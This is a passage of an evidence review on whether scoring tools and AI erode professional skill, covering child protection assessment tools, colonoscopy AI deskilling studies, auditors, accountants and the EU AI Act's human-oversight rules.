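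The Queensland research is better evidence that newcomers failed to acquire skill than that experienced staff lost it. An ethnographer can see that a worker handles a conversation with a parent badly, but can't tell how the worker would have handled it without the tools. Gillingham also began the research after the tools were introduced, so there was no earlier measurement to compare with. The fieldwork was only about three years after the Forster report, which is a short time for established skills to fade.

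The lack of qualified staff is a serious problem for either interpretation, because people with no social work training might have looked inexpert even without the tools. SDM's developers insisted that the tools could only supplement professional judgement, and Gillingham writes that they were horrified to learn how few of the workers were qualified. Gillingham also acknowledges that research on whether qualified social workers perform better is sparse and mixed, so it's hard to say how much of the pattern the lack of qualified staff explains.

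Queensland has since changed how it uses SDM. Child Safety's *Structured Decision Making*, the state policy in force since April 2025, covers a safety assessment and separate assessments of the child's and the parents' strengths and needs, but not the Family Risk Evaluation Tool. Under the policy, staff are to use the tools together with professional judgement, as the developers had wanted. New fieldwork is needed to find out whether they now do so.

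### English forms and the Munro review

In the 2000s, the English government had councils record children's cases in the Integrated Children's System, a set of standard electronic forms with deadlines. The system didn't calculate a risk score, so it shows what forms and deadlines can do on their own. *Performing "Initial Assessment"* (Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues, 2010) describes how busy staff at the first stage of assessment took short cuts to meet the deadlines, which made mistakes more likely.

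In 2010, the government commissioned Munro to review child protection in England. *THE SAAF STUDY*, the published plan for the English trial, summarises the review's main argument that earlier reforms had tried to improve assessment with more regulation, guidance and procedures, when they should have developed social workers' ability to analyse cases and make decisions. Munro recommended moving from a culture of prescription and compliance to one that valued professional judgement, and giving staff the knowledge and skills to exercise it.

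From 2013, the government relaxed some of the rules by replacing the separate "initial" and "core" assessments, each with its own deadline, with a single assessment that could take up to 45 working days. Macdonald and colleagues collected their 174 assessments after this change, and most still contained very little analysis. This suggests that removing a prescriptive rule doesn't give people a skill they never learned. But social workers may have had the skill and lacked the time to use it, or earlier generations may not have written better assessments either.

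Youth justice and probation went through similar changes. From 2000, youth offending teams in England and Wales used a form called Asset, on which workers rated 12 areas of a young person's life from 0 to 4 by how strongly each was linked to offending. From 2009, the total score helped determine how intensively the team worked with the young person. Asset's replacement, AssetPlus, dropped these ratings and put more emphasis on explaining the young person's behaviour. In adult probation, Mair, Burke and Taylor asked officers about a long assessment called OASys and took the title of their 2006 article, *The Worst Tax Form You've Ever Seen?*, from one description of it. Officers can hate a form and still assess people well, so their complaints are better evidence about workload than about skill.

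### The same pattern without an algorithm

A researcher could see much the same behavior in an office with no scoring tool as in one that had bought an algorithm. If each worker there had 30 families, inspectors audited the files every quarter, and most staff left within two years, workers would write what the auditors look for. Managers would check dates and signatures, because those are quick to check and missing ones cause trouble. New staff would copy whoever sat next to them.

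Munro gives the example of a team that gets used to skipping steps in the manual because there isn't time to follow them all. If a child then comes to harm, managers may blame the worker in that case and not notice that the whole team skips steps. ANZSOC's *Child Protection Under Pressure*, a commentary on a recent inquiry in Queensland, observes that services under strain often fall back on procedural certainty, by tightening thresholds or increasing surveillance, instead of investing in lasting relationships with families.

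A scoring tool could still make matters worse, because it gives auditors one more thing to check and overworked assessors a ready-made conclusion. But researchers can't establish that it does by observing only offices that have the tool.

None of the studies described here tested the same workers' unaided assessments before and after they began using a tool, or followed a single office through all six steps. The evidence about ignored tools comes from Queensland, about weak analysis from England, and about edited scores from Wisconsin. Because these findings come from three different systems, they don't show that the full sequence happened anywhere, though it may have.

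### Whether structure helps beginners

A tool can only stop newcomers from learning to assess cases if they would otherwise have had a chance to learn. The Wisconsin agency's programme director could hire only new graduates, and its supervisors had too many cases to sit down with each new hire every day. Without a form, a new caseworker there might get little guidance. With one, they would at least know to ask who else lives in the house and whether the child is sleeping.

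Even Gillingham, the main critic of Queensland's tools, found that they were most valuable to new practitioners, who lacked the experience to know what to do. In *Decision Making in Child and Family Welfare* (2017), Gillingham, Harnett and colleagues later interviewed 30 frontline practitioners at three non-government agencies in Queensland. They used a range of tools and practice frameworks and generally found them supportive, though this doesn't show that they became more skilled. Their views differ sharply from those of the government staff a decade earlier, perhaps because the agencies did different work or used different tools.

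*A Digital Tool for Culturally Responsive Reflection and Case Conceptualization* reports similar reactions to a tool for staff who support refugee children. One participant said it could give some direction to someone stuck on a case. Another thought experienced staff wouldn't learn much from it, but a third participant said it gave them a much broader view of what to consider. This was a usability study of a tool meant to prompt reflection, so their comments may not apply to tools that produce a binding score.

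The English trial is the best test of whether structure improves assessments. Macdonald and colleagues randomly assigned whole social work teams to use SAAF or continue as usual. The SAAF teams had two days of training and a half-day refresher. For complex cases, they were meant to complete three summary grids and an analysis of what would probably happen to the child if nothing changed. These tasks require social workers to weigh the facts, so SAAF is more a guide to thinking than a scoring tool.

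SAAF made no meaningful difference to the quality of the assessments. The researchers rated each assessment on 40 items and found statistically significant differences in only three areas, all slightly favouring the teams without SAAF. They also found no difference in how many children were referred again or needed a second child protection plan, but this evidence is weak because one authority supplied no data, others joined late, and only 33 children in the whole trial had a second plan. The comparison of assessment quality is more informative, but it covered whole teams, so the average could have hidden a benefit for beginners.

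A tool might help beginners at first and hold them back later. In the first month, a list of questions could stop a new caseworker from forgetting something important. After two years, the same caseworker might still depend on the list and be unable to explain why one answer matters more than another. Researchers could therefore conclude that the tool helps or harms staff depending on whether they studied them in their first month or after two years.

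A trial could test both claims. An agency could randomly assign teams of new caseworkers to start with or without a tool, giving both groups the same caseload and supervision. After a month, and again after two years, every caseworker would assess the same set of simulated families without the tool. The agency would need to track who quit, because if the weakest caseworkers left one group faster, that group's average score would rise even if the remaining caseworkers had learned nothing more.

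## Measured skill loss in medicine, auditing and accounting

Some hospitals switch their software on and off, and one firm took its accountants' software away altogether. These cases give a more direct view of skill loss than the child protection studies, which didn't test whether workers had become worse at assessing without a tool. However, the tasks are quite different from assessing a family or an older person.

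### A fall in unassisted detection

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers. Some hospitals now use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks.

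In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial, and it then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

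The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The reported fall of 6.0% is in percentage points, which is a relative fall of 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall could be slight or could be more than a third of the original rate.

The study didn't measure diagnostic accuracy, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* misreports the figure as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy.

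### Other explanations for the fall

The before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The centres did 795 of the relevant colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. They couldn't adjust for what wasn't recorded, including why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy and how long the doctors had spent looking.

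The results with AI switched on make the fall harder to interpret. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on days without AI but lower than the 28.4% they had managed before it arrived. The doctors may have got worse, with AI making up only part of the loss, or the winter patients may have had fewer adenomas. Either could explain why both rates were below the earlier one.

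The fall was also uneven. The rate fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, so by a rough calculation those five doctors account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The rate fell furthest at the two centres where it had started highest. Regression to the mean, which Budzyń and colleagues mention, could explain this, since a centre with an unusually high rate in one period will probably have a lower one in the next, whatever software it uses. It could explain the fall across the four centres as a group only if all four had started with unusually high rates by chance.

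Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and it's hard to believe that within three months they forgot what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. They cite a mammography experiment in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support. If so, the doctors could recover by concentrating again rather than relearning a skill, though a patient with a missed adenoma is no better off either way.

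### Replies to the Polish study

A commentary published with the study called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior", according to an article on The Hospitalist's website.

By December 2025, they had become more cautious. In their reply to three letters about the study, they and their colleague Yuichi Mori called the work hypothesis-generating and said better studies were needed to find out whether the effect was real.

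In one of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that the doctors were reallocating their skill. A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths might put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This is possible, but the Polish study didn't measure whether doctors got better at anything else. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov noted that the adenoma rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, a different kind of growth. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions because they take more mental effort to detect.

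### Results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when doctors stop using AI completely. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

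The table compares the results with those from Poland. An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors working without AI were less likely to find something after they had been exposed to AI than before.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure | Odds ratio, after exposure against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
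| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group after the AI was removed. The interval for the experienced doctors includes a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish estimate. The Polish interval extends up to 0.89, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other.

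The Norwegian and Polish studies also measured different things. The Norwegian rate counts only polyps (growths of any type) at least 5 millimetres across. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the doctors there may have been missing mostly small growths, some of which the Norwegian rate would not count.

Timing could also explain the difference. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse in concentration better than a loss of ability.

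The less experienced doctors' detection rate was 31.9% at the start and 36.3% at the end, but this apparent lasting improvement vanished once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. Three of the doctors with lower rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so the group average came mostly from colleagues with higher rates. The adjusted comparison doesn't appear to allow for differences between patients. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors' patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which tend to raise the detection rate, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed.

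*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a Japanese hospital that put AI in half its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, detection without AI didn't decline. According to Okumura and colleagues' commentary (2026), the study covered 53 doctors, and those who had started with high detection rates continued to improve without AI, while the others showed no significant change. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide some harm from the software, and nobody knows how much they would have improved if the hospital hadn't bought it.

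Hospitals may still have good reason to use AI despite the risk of skill loss. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that got the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that didn't. The study doesn't show how doctors who had the software would have performed without it. An accompanying editorial warned that trainees could come to depend on the software and that it could hide gaps in their skill until they had to work without it.

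### Evidence and analogy in medicine

Unlike most of the medical literature on deskilling, the colonoscopy studies measure skill. None of the 22 papers in the systematic review by Natali and colleagues tested clinicians without their tools. The Polish study, now the most cited, came out eight days after the journal accepted the review, so the review couldn't include it.

Natali and colleagues list 17 concerns from these sources, including worse physical examinations, poorer communication with patients and weaker moral judgement. The list is a useful guide to what researchers could test, but the number of papers that raise a concern isn't a good measure of how likely it is to be true, because the papers often cite one another and many draw on the same examples from aviation. Natali and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no clearly defined way to measure deskilling and that researchers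 often confuse it with a failure to acquire skill.

A year later, the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* still found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

Reviewers can make the evidence for deskilling look stronger by including cases of automation bias. A summary of Heudel's *Artificial intelligence in medicine* lists three pieces of concrete evidence, including the Polish result and a 12% rise in false alarms when radiologists received wrong prompts from AI. Natali and colleagues describe a similar study from 2003, in which trainee doctors read heart traces less accurately when a computer had given the wrong label. Both results show that wrong advice can mislead doctors, but not that the doctors had become worse at reading scans or heart traces on their own.

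Surveys have the same limits as interviews. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) cites one in which 70% of American nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. They may be right, but people can overestimate a loss they have read about and overlook a gradual one.

### Auditors and the theory of technology dominance

In 1998, the accounting researchers Arnold and Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance to explain what happens when professionals use software that recommends a judgement. According to the theory, how much people rely on the software depends on their experience, the difficulty of the task, their familiarity with the software and how closely its decision process resembles their own. Novices are most at risk because they don't know enough to tell when a recommendation is wrong, so the software in effect makes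 the decision. The theory also predicts that, in the long run, professionals will lose skill and the profession will stop adding to its knowledge.

TheorizeIt, a reference site on theories about information systems, lists several experiments on the earlier parts of the theory, including one that compared the judgements of experts and novices who had such software. These experiments can show how software affects a decision while someone is using it. To test the prediction about long-term loss, auditors need to work without the software, and the test should cover more than one kind of knowledge. An auditor may be able to list the risks a retailer usually faces (declarative knowledge) but not know how to investigate them in a particular shop's accounts (procedural knowledge).

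Audit firms provide a natural comparison because some use more restrictive software than others. Restrictive software leaves auditors little room to skip or add steps. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) discuss Dowling and Leech's case study of one firm's system. New auditors felt empowered by the system and thought they knew much more than they would have without it. Experienced auditors found that it stopped them from using their own knowledge to decide which areas to concentrate on. Sutton and colleagues compare the new auditors to assembly-line workers, and write that other research suggests restrictive systems have made it harder for auditors to acquire knowledge.

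That conclusion is plausible, but differences between firms may reflect whom they hire rather than what their software does. A firm may choose restrictive software because it expects to hire inexperienced people, just as child welfare agencies may buy scoring tools because their staff keep leaving. Its auditors could then do worse on a knowledge test even if the software had taught them something.

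Audit firms say they can manage the risk. *AI Use in Auditing*, a qualitative study, found them prepared to control how they introduce AI and to train early-career auditors. It describes the firms' plans but doesn't test whether their auditors have kept or gained skills.

### A randomised trial with software engineers

An experiment in another profession suggests that the new auditors' confidence is a poor guide to what they had learned. Scientific American describes a trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half to use an AI assistant as well. Everyone then took a quiz on what the task had taught them. The engineers with the assistant averaged 50%, and those without it averaged 67%. Those with the assistant did particularly badly on questions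 about finding errors in code.

Because the researchers assigned the engineers at random, this study is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between audit firms. The quiz covered what the engineers had just had the chance to learn, so the study concerns failure to acquire skill. It doesn't show that they forgot anything they already knew, or that the gap would remain after a month of practice.

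The weakness in finding errors matters most for people who supervise a tool. Someone who can produce working code with an assistant but can't find errors in it will struggle to notice when the assistant fails. Similarly, a new caseworker might learn to fill in a form correctly without learning to recognise a case the form handles badly.

### The accountants who lost their software

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, describes an IT services firm that stopped using its software for managing fixed assets. Fixed assets are things a business owns and uses for years, such as machines, and accountants spread their cost over that time. A company that buys a machine for €100,000 and expects it to last ten years might record a cost of €10,000 a year. If it sells the machine after six years for €30,000, the books still value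 it at €40,000, so the accountant has to record a loss of €10,000. The arithmetic is simple, but the accountant has to know which steps to take and when.

The accountants had used the software, which wasn't AI, for more than a decade, and it had seemed to automate this work effectively. By the time managers withdrew it, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports that they couldn't complete the work without it, which caused major problems for clients.

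Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, trace the loss to complacency among both the accountants and the organisation. As the accountants relied more on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, to whether its results were right and to maintaining their competence. Each lapse makes the others worse. Accountants who no longer understand the calculation can't check its result, and if they stop checking, they have little reason to maintain that understanding. The researchers warn that workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss.

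This is the clearest example of professionals being unable to do a task after losing their tool, but it covers only one firm, and nobody tested the accountants before they got the software. After more than ten years with it, some of them may never have done the work by hand, in which case they never acquired the skill. Some of the trouble may also have come from the sudden change, since people who lose a system they work with are slower for a while even if they understand the task.

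Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation. But losing a skill is dangerous when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand. An example would be a Wisconsin caseworker who has to defend a recommendation in court but can only explain why a child needs a particular foster home by citing the score.

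### What carries over to assessors

Colonoscopy software helps doctors spot polyps and leaves them to decide what to do, whereas an interview-based tool relies on the assessor to notice the facts and then weighs them. The Polish result is therefore weak evidence that assessors will stop noticing bruises or empty kitchens. The accounting case is a closer comparison because the software had taken over working out the answer.

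Assessors may be more likely than endoscopists to lose the skill that their tool replaces. *Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper on medicine, summarises the usual explanation for skill loss: people who delegate a task get fewer chances to repeat it, have mistakes corrected and consolidate what they learn. The Polish doctors still examined the whole bowel themselves, on some days without AI, whereas Australian aged care assessors never decide the level of ongoing home support. Assessors may also work this way for years, as the accountants did, while the Polish study covered about three months of exposure.

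Doctors and assessors differ even more in the feedback they get. When a doctor removes a growth, a laboratory can identify it. Doctors seldom hear about the adenomas they miss, but they get some reliable answers. An assessor who privately thinks a level 3 is too low may never learn what happened to the person, so keeping a private opinion isn't enough to maintain the skill.

Other differences make skill loss less likely. Assessors who supply the inputs still have to talk to people, watch them and decide what an answer means, so they keep practising those skills. Those who decide first and fill in the form afterwards, as Gillingham found in Queensland, also keep practising how to weigh the information. Some assessors have little skill to lose. The VI-SPDAT's designers wanted interviewers to need no special training, so an interviewer who has only ever used that tool never developed the skill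 of setting priorities.

The assessor's role could still shrink. Natali and colleagues cite research by Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan on AI projects in places with few resources, where developers often treated local experts as data collectors and overlooked most of what they knew. This resembles the "data labor" that Saxena and Guha describe among caseworkers. Experts in that position may keep their knowledge for years, but newcomers who only collect data have no obvious way to acquire it.

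Any loss of skill would also be much harder to detect among assessors. The Polish researchers could count adenomas because every colonoscopy produced a result within days, but they still needed more than 1,400 unassisted procedures to find a six-point fall in the detection rate, and that estimate had a wide margin of error. Child protection has no agreed equivalent measure, since even foster placement partly reflects the workers' own decisions.

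An assessor also supplies the information that anyone would use to check the score. If a nurse gradually gets worse at noticing memory problems, the nurse will record fewer of them and the tool will calculate a lower level of need. That score will be consistent with the file, so a reviewer who reads only the file will agree with it. A second doctor can check a colonoscopy by examining the same bowel, but to check a home assessment, an agency would have to send a second assessor to the same home before the person's condition changed.

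The accounting firm discovered that it had lost skills when it withdrew the software and the work stopped getting done. An agency that withdrew a scoring tool might get no such warning, because its assessors would keep writing recommendations, and a bad recommendation can look much like a good one when it is written.

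## Arrangements meant to preserve professional judgement

Because lost skill is hard to detect, most proposals for protecting professional judgement change how assessors work while they still have the tool. Each deals with only part of the problem. For example, a right to override scores does little for an assessor who never learned to assess, and practice without the tool won't help an assessor who recognises a wrong score but has to accept it.

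### Judgement before the score

One way to reduce deference is to have assessors write down their own view before the software shows them the score. A nurse who has interviewed a man at home might write that he needs level 4 help because he can't wash or dress alone, and only then see that the tool puts him at level 3. If the nurse then changes the recommendation, they also write down why. Forming a view first gives the nurse regular practice at weighing facts, so it may also protect skill. The written record lets the agency see how often scores change assessors' minds, which it can't learn from override rates.

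People can still abandon a correct answer after committing to it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, participants dropped a correct answer for wrong advice 1.0 times in 12, and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times.

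Everyone in the experiment answered before seeing the advice, so the results don't show that answering first is useless. People who saw the advice straight away might have followed it more. The participants also had little at stake and didn't need to know anything about cars. Douglas County's child protection teams mostly stuck to their initial view, but they had case records and colleagues to consult.

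With interview-based tools, a nurse who has written "level 4" and then sees the tool give level 3 may go back and edit the answers until the two match. The software would have to save the original answers and log any later change, and assessors would need a legitimate way to disagree with the result.

### Overrides with reasons that someone reads

A formal override gives assessors back some authority, which is what the Australian Senate's bill and the Ombudsman's recommendation are meant to do. But assessors who can override a tool don't necessarily do it well. In probation and bail, most of the overrides researchers have studied made predictions worse. Written reasons are meant to help an agency tell good overrides from bad ones.

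The caseworker for the Wisconsin child who becomes severely depressed every December would override the tool's result and write that a crisis is likely within two months. A senior colleague would later check whether the case notes supported that reason. If several caseworkers gave similar reasons, the agency would have evidence that the 30-day window was missing predictable crises, and possibly that the tool was a poor fit with staff training.

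Reviewing the reasons staff give for disagreeing with a score matters more than providing a text box for them. If nobody reads the reasons, staff will soon learn to write "professional judgement" and move on. Requiring reasons only for disagreements also makes agreeing the easier choice. An agency could avoid this by asking for a short reason in every case, or by reviewing a random sample of cases in which staff accepted the score.

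Matschak and colleagues likewise suggest that software should make users justify accepting its advice, though they didn't test this. A reviewer should also judge the reasoning before learning the outcome, because a sensible decision to close a case can look reckless if a child is later hurt.

### Explanations of the score

Explanations are supposed to help assessors decide when to trust a score. The software might show that three earlier reports raised a family's score and that the parents' ages lowered it. An assessor who knows that two of those reports were malicious can then discount the score.

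Matschak and colleagues tested this in their car experiment by randomly showing such explanations to 102 of the 200 participants. People who saw them rated the AI as somewhat more transparent. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how perceived transparency was related to following wrong advice:

| Route from perceived transparency to following wrong advice | Estimated effect |
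|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible for the decision | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

On this account, understanding the AI helps people spot its mistakes, but it also makes them trust the AI more and feel less responsible, and these two effects outweigh the benefit.

The warning is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the table suggests. The researchers randomised the explanations, not how transparent people thought the AI was. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching to a wrong answer was only 0.105, which could easily have arisen by chance in a sample of 200. Participants also rated the AI after finishing the task, so those who had followed its advice may have described it as clear and competent to justify what they had done.

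The total effect on following correct advice was almost identical, at +0.174. People who found the AI transparent seem to have followed more of its advice, good and bad. Following more advice doesn't help when the AI is wrong half the time, but it might with a more accurate tool. The experiment is good evidence that explanations don't reliably prevent over-reliance, but much weaker evidence that they cause it. A research review, *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (2026), similarly reports that more information doesn't always improve decisions and can add to people's mental load.

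The most useful explanation for an assessor may be a plain statement of what the score leaves out, such as the current allegation in the Colorado trial. Matschak and colleagues also recommend stating a tool's known limits and warning users when an explanation may be imprecise. The people being scored would still need explanations to contest a decision, even if explanations did nothing for assessors.

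### Practice without the tool

Regular practice without the tool is meant to help experienced staff keep their skills and newcomers develop them. Once a month, for example, an assessor could read a closed case with the score removed, decide what help the person needed and discuss the reasons with colleagues. This would work even where the score is binding. An Australian aged care assessor could practise choosing a funding level even though they can't choose one in a real case.

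Practising without the score is safer on closed cases than on live ones. If the Colorado results are right and children suffer less harm when teams can see a score, hiding it in live cases would put some children at risk. Closed case files give no practice at interviewing, but an agency could hire actors for that, as the Australians did in their 2022 trial.

After AI arrived, the Polish doctors in the colonoscopy research still did almost half of their procedures without it, yet their unassisted detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, ordinary unassisted work on alternate days wasn't enough to prevent it. Practice may work better when someone checks the result and discusses mistakes, which is how trainees normally learn.

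### Feedback on outcomes

Assessors can't learn much from practice if they never find out what happened to the people they assessed. An agency could send a nurse a short report six months after each assessment, saying whether the person had fallen, gone into hospital or asked for more help. This could build the nurse's skill, and could also help the nurse decide when to defer to the tool by showing when it tends to be wrong.

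The outcome of a single case can mislead assessors about how far to trust a tool. *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* reports that people often under-used an algorithm's advice, especially after it made early errors, and relied on it more after early successes. Once they had rejected its advice, they tended to reject it again. Two assessors using the same tool could therefore develop opposite habits because of what happened in their first few cases.

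Caseworkers may misjudge a risk score if they learn outcomes one case at a time. In the Colorado trial, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of entering foster care within two years. Even if that figure is right, about six out of seven children with that score won't enter care in that time, and a caseworker who hears about them individually may conclude that the tool exaggerates. It would be better to report the outcomes of 100 such children together. If staff also recorded their own predictions before seeing the scores, the agency could compare both with the outcomes and tell each team where it did better than the tool.

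### Letting staff choose what is recorded

If a tool has no place for what staff are trained to look for, letting them override it won't make it fit their training better. An agency could ask assessors to go through recent cases and mark facts that changed their view but had no field on the form, such as a violent relative's visits or a daughter who is about to move away. Developers and staff could then decide whether each fact should affect the score, appear in the notes or prompt a second look.

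Wisconsin's 7ei team meetings suggest that staff will value a tool built around their training. In Los Angeles, restoring questions that community members wanted made the interview longer but did not meaningfully change the tool's accuracy, so a better fit needn't make predictions worse.

Staff involvement has limits. Toronto consulted frontline staff and service users when it designed its intake form, but people still gave inconsistent answers in noisy lobbies. Staff may also want to record things that the people they assess would rather keep private.

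### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers the design of "high-risk" AI systems. Providers, who develop the systems, must enable the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output in any particular situation. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026.

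The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. As of December 2026, most of these duties don't yet apply to the kinds of system listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems used to decide who gets public services.

| Provision | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
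| Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| Article 26(7) | Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
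| Article 26(11) | Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about them | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |

The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and from the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lawmakers postponed the deadlines partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also changed Article 4, which had required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Organisations now need only take measures to support it and don't have to guarantee any particular level.

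Many assessment tools would probably count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page summarises draft guidelines whose examples include AI that ranks elderly people for limited hours of home care and AI that scores people's eligibility for social housing. A points formula that people wrote by hand, like the VI-SPDAT's, may not count as AI under the Act, however much influence it has.

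The Act requires that someone have the power to override a tool's output, but that person needn't be the assessor. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, so an agency could give the power to an official at headquarters who never meets the person being assessed. For certain biometric identifications, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm a match, but it sets no such rule for scores used to decide someone's care. Employers must inform staff about a tool under Article 26(7), but the Act doesn't require them to involve staff in designing it.

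The duty on deference is also weak, because someone can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong score. In Skitka's experiment with crews, training about the bias reduced only one of the two types of error. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can add an on-screen warning but has no control over the 12 minutes a caseworker has for each family.

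### Green's objection to human oversight

The researcher Ben Green makes the more basic objection that people often can't do the checking that oversight laws expect of them, so the laws can make a poor tool look acceptable. An agency using a tool barely better than chance could require a caseworker to approve every result, then assure the public that a human makes the final decision. The tool would be no more accurate, and the caseworker would probably be blamed for its mistakes.

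According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Green proposes putting the burden on institutions by requiring an agency to justify and evaluate a system, then submit it for democratic review and approval.

Human oversight sometimes works. Staff in Allegheny investigated many children whose scores were too low because of a computing error, which they couldn't have done without discretion. An assessor may also know things a review board can't, such as that a particular child becomes depressed every December. Institutions and assessors catch different mistakes, so an agency can reasonably want checks by both.

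The AI Act also sets requirements for high-risk systems besides human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance and accuracy among them. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to deal with risks that persist despite these other requirements.

Still, Green is right that an agency should show a tool is good enough before it relies on staff to catch the remaining errors. It should also test whether staff can catch them. It could plant wrong scores in simulated cases, give assessors their usual amount of time and count how many they catch. If assessors catch very few, the agency shouldn't present their approval as a safeguard.

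### AI that takes notes and drafts assessments

AI transcription tools now also do some of social workers' writing. They record, transcribe and summarise conversations, and some draft the case note or assessment. By February 2026, 85 local authorities in the UK were using such tools for social care, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research cited in CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The institute, which studies data and AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Almost all the social workers reported meaningful benefits, including time saved on paperwork, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. A social worker who doesn't have to type can also look at the person who is talking.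 Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) mentions better relationships with the people social workers support and a better work-life balance.

These are interviewees' own accounts, and people can misjudge how much time they save. *Generative AI, Critical Thinking and Social Work Practice* (Gillon, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) cites research on American police in which AI didn't speed up report writing, although officers thought it did. Councils could time the work, including checking the draft. Government Technology reports that councils' own evaluations have focused more on efficiency than on the effects on people receiving care.

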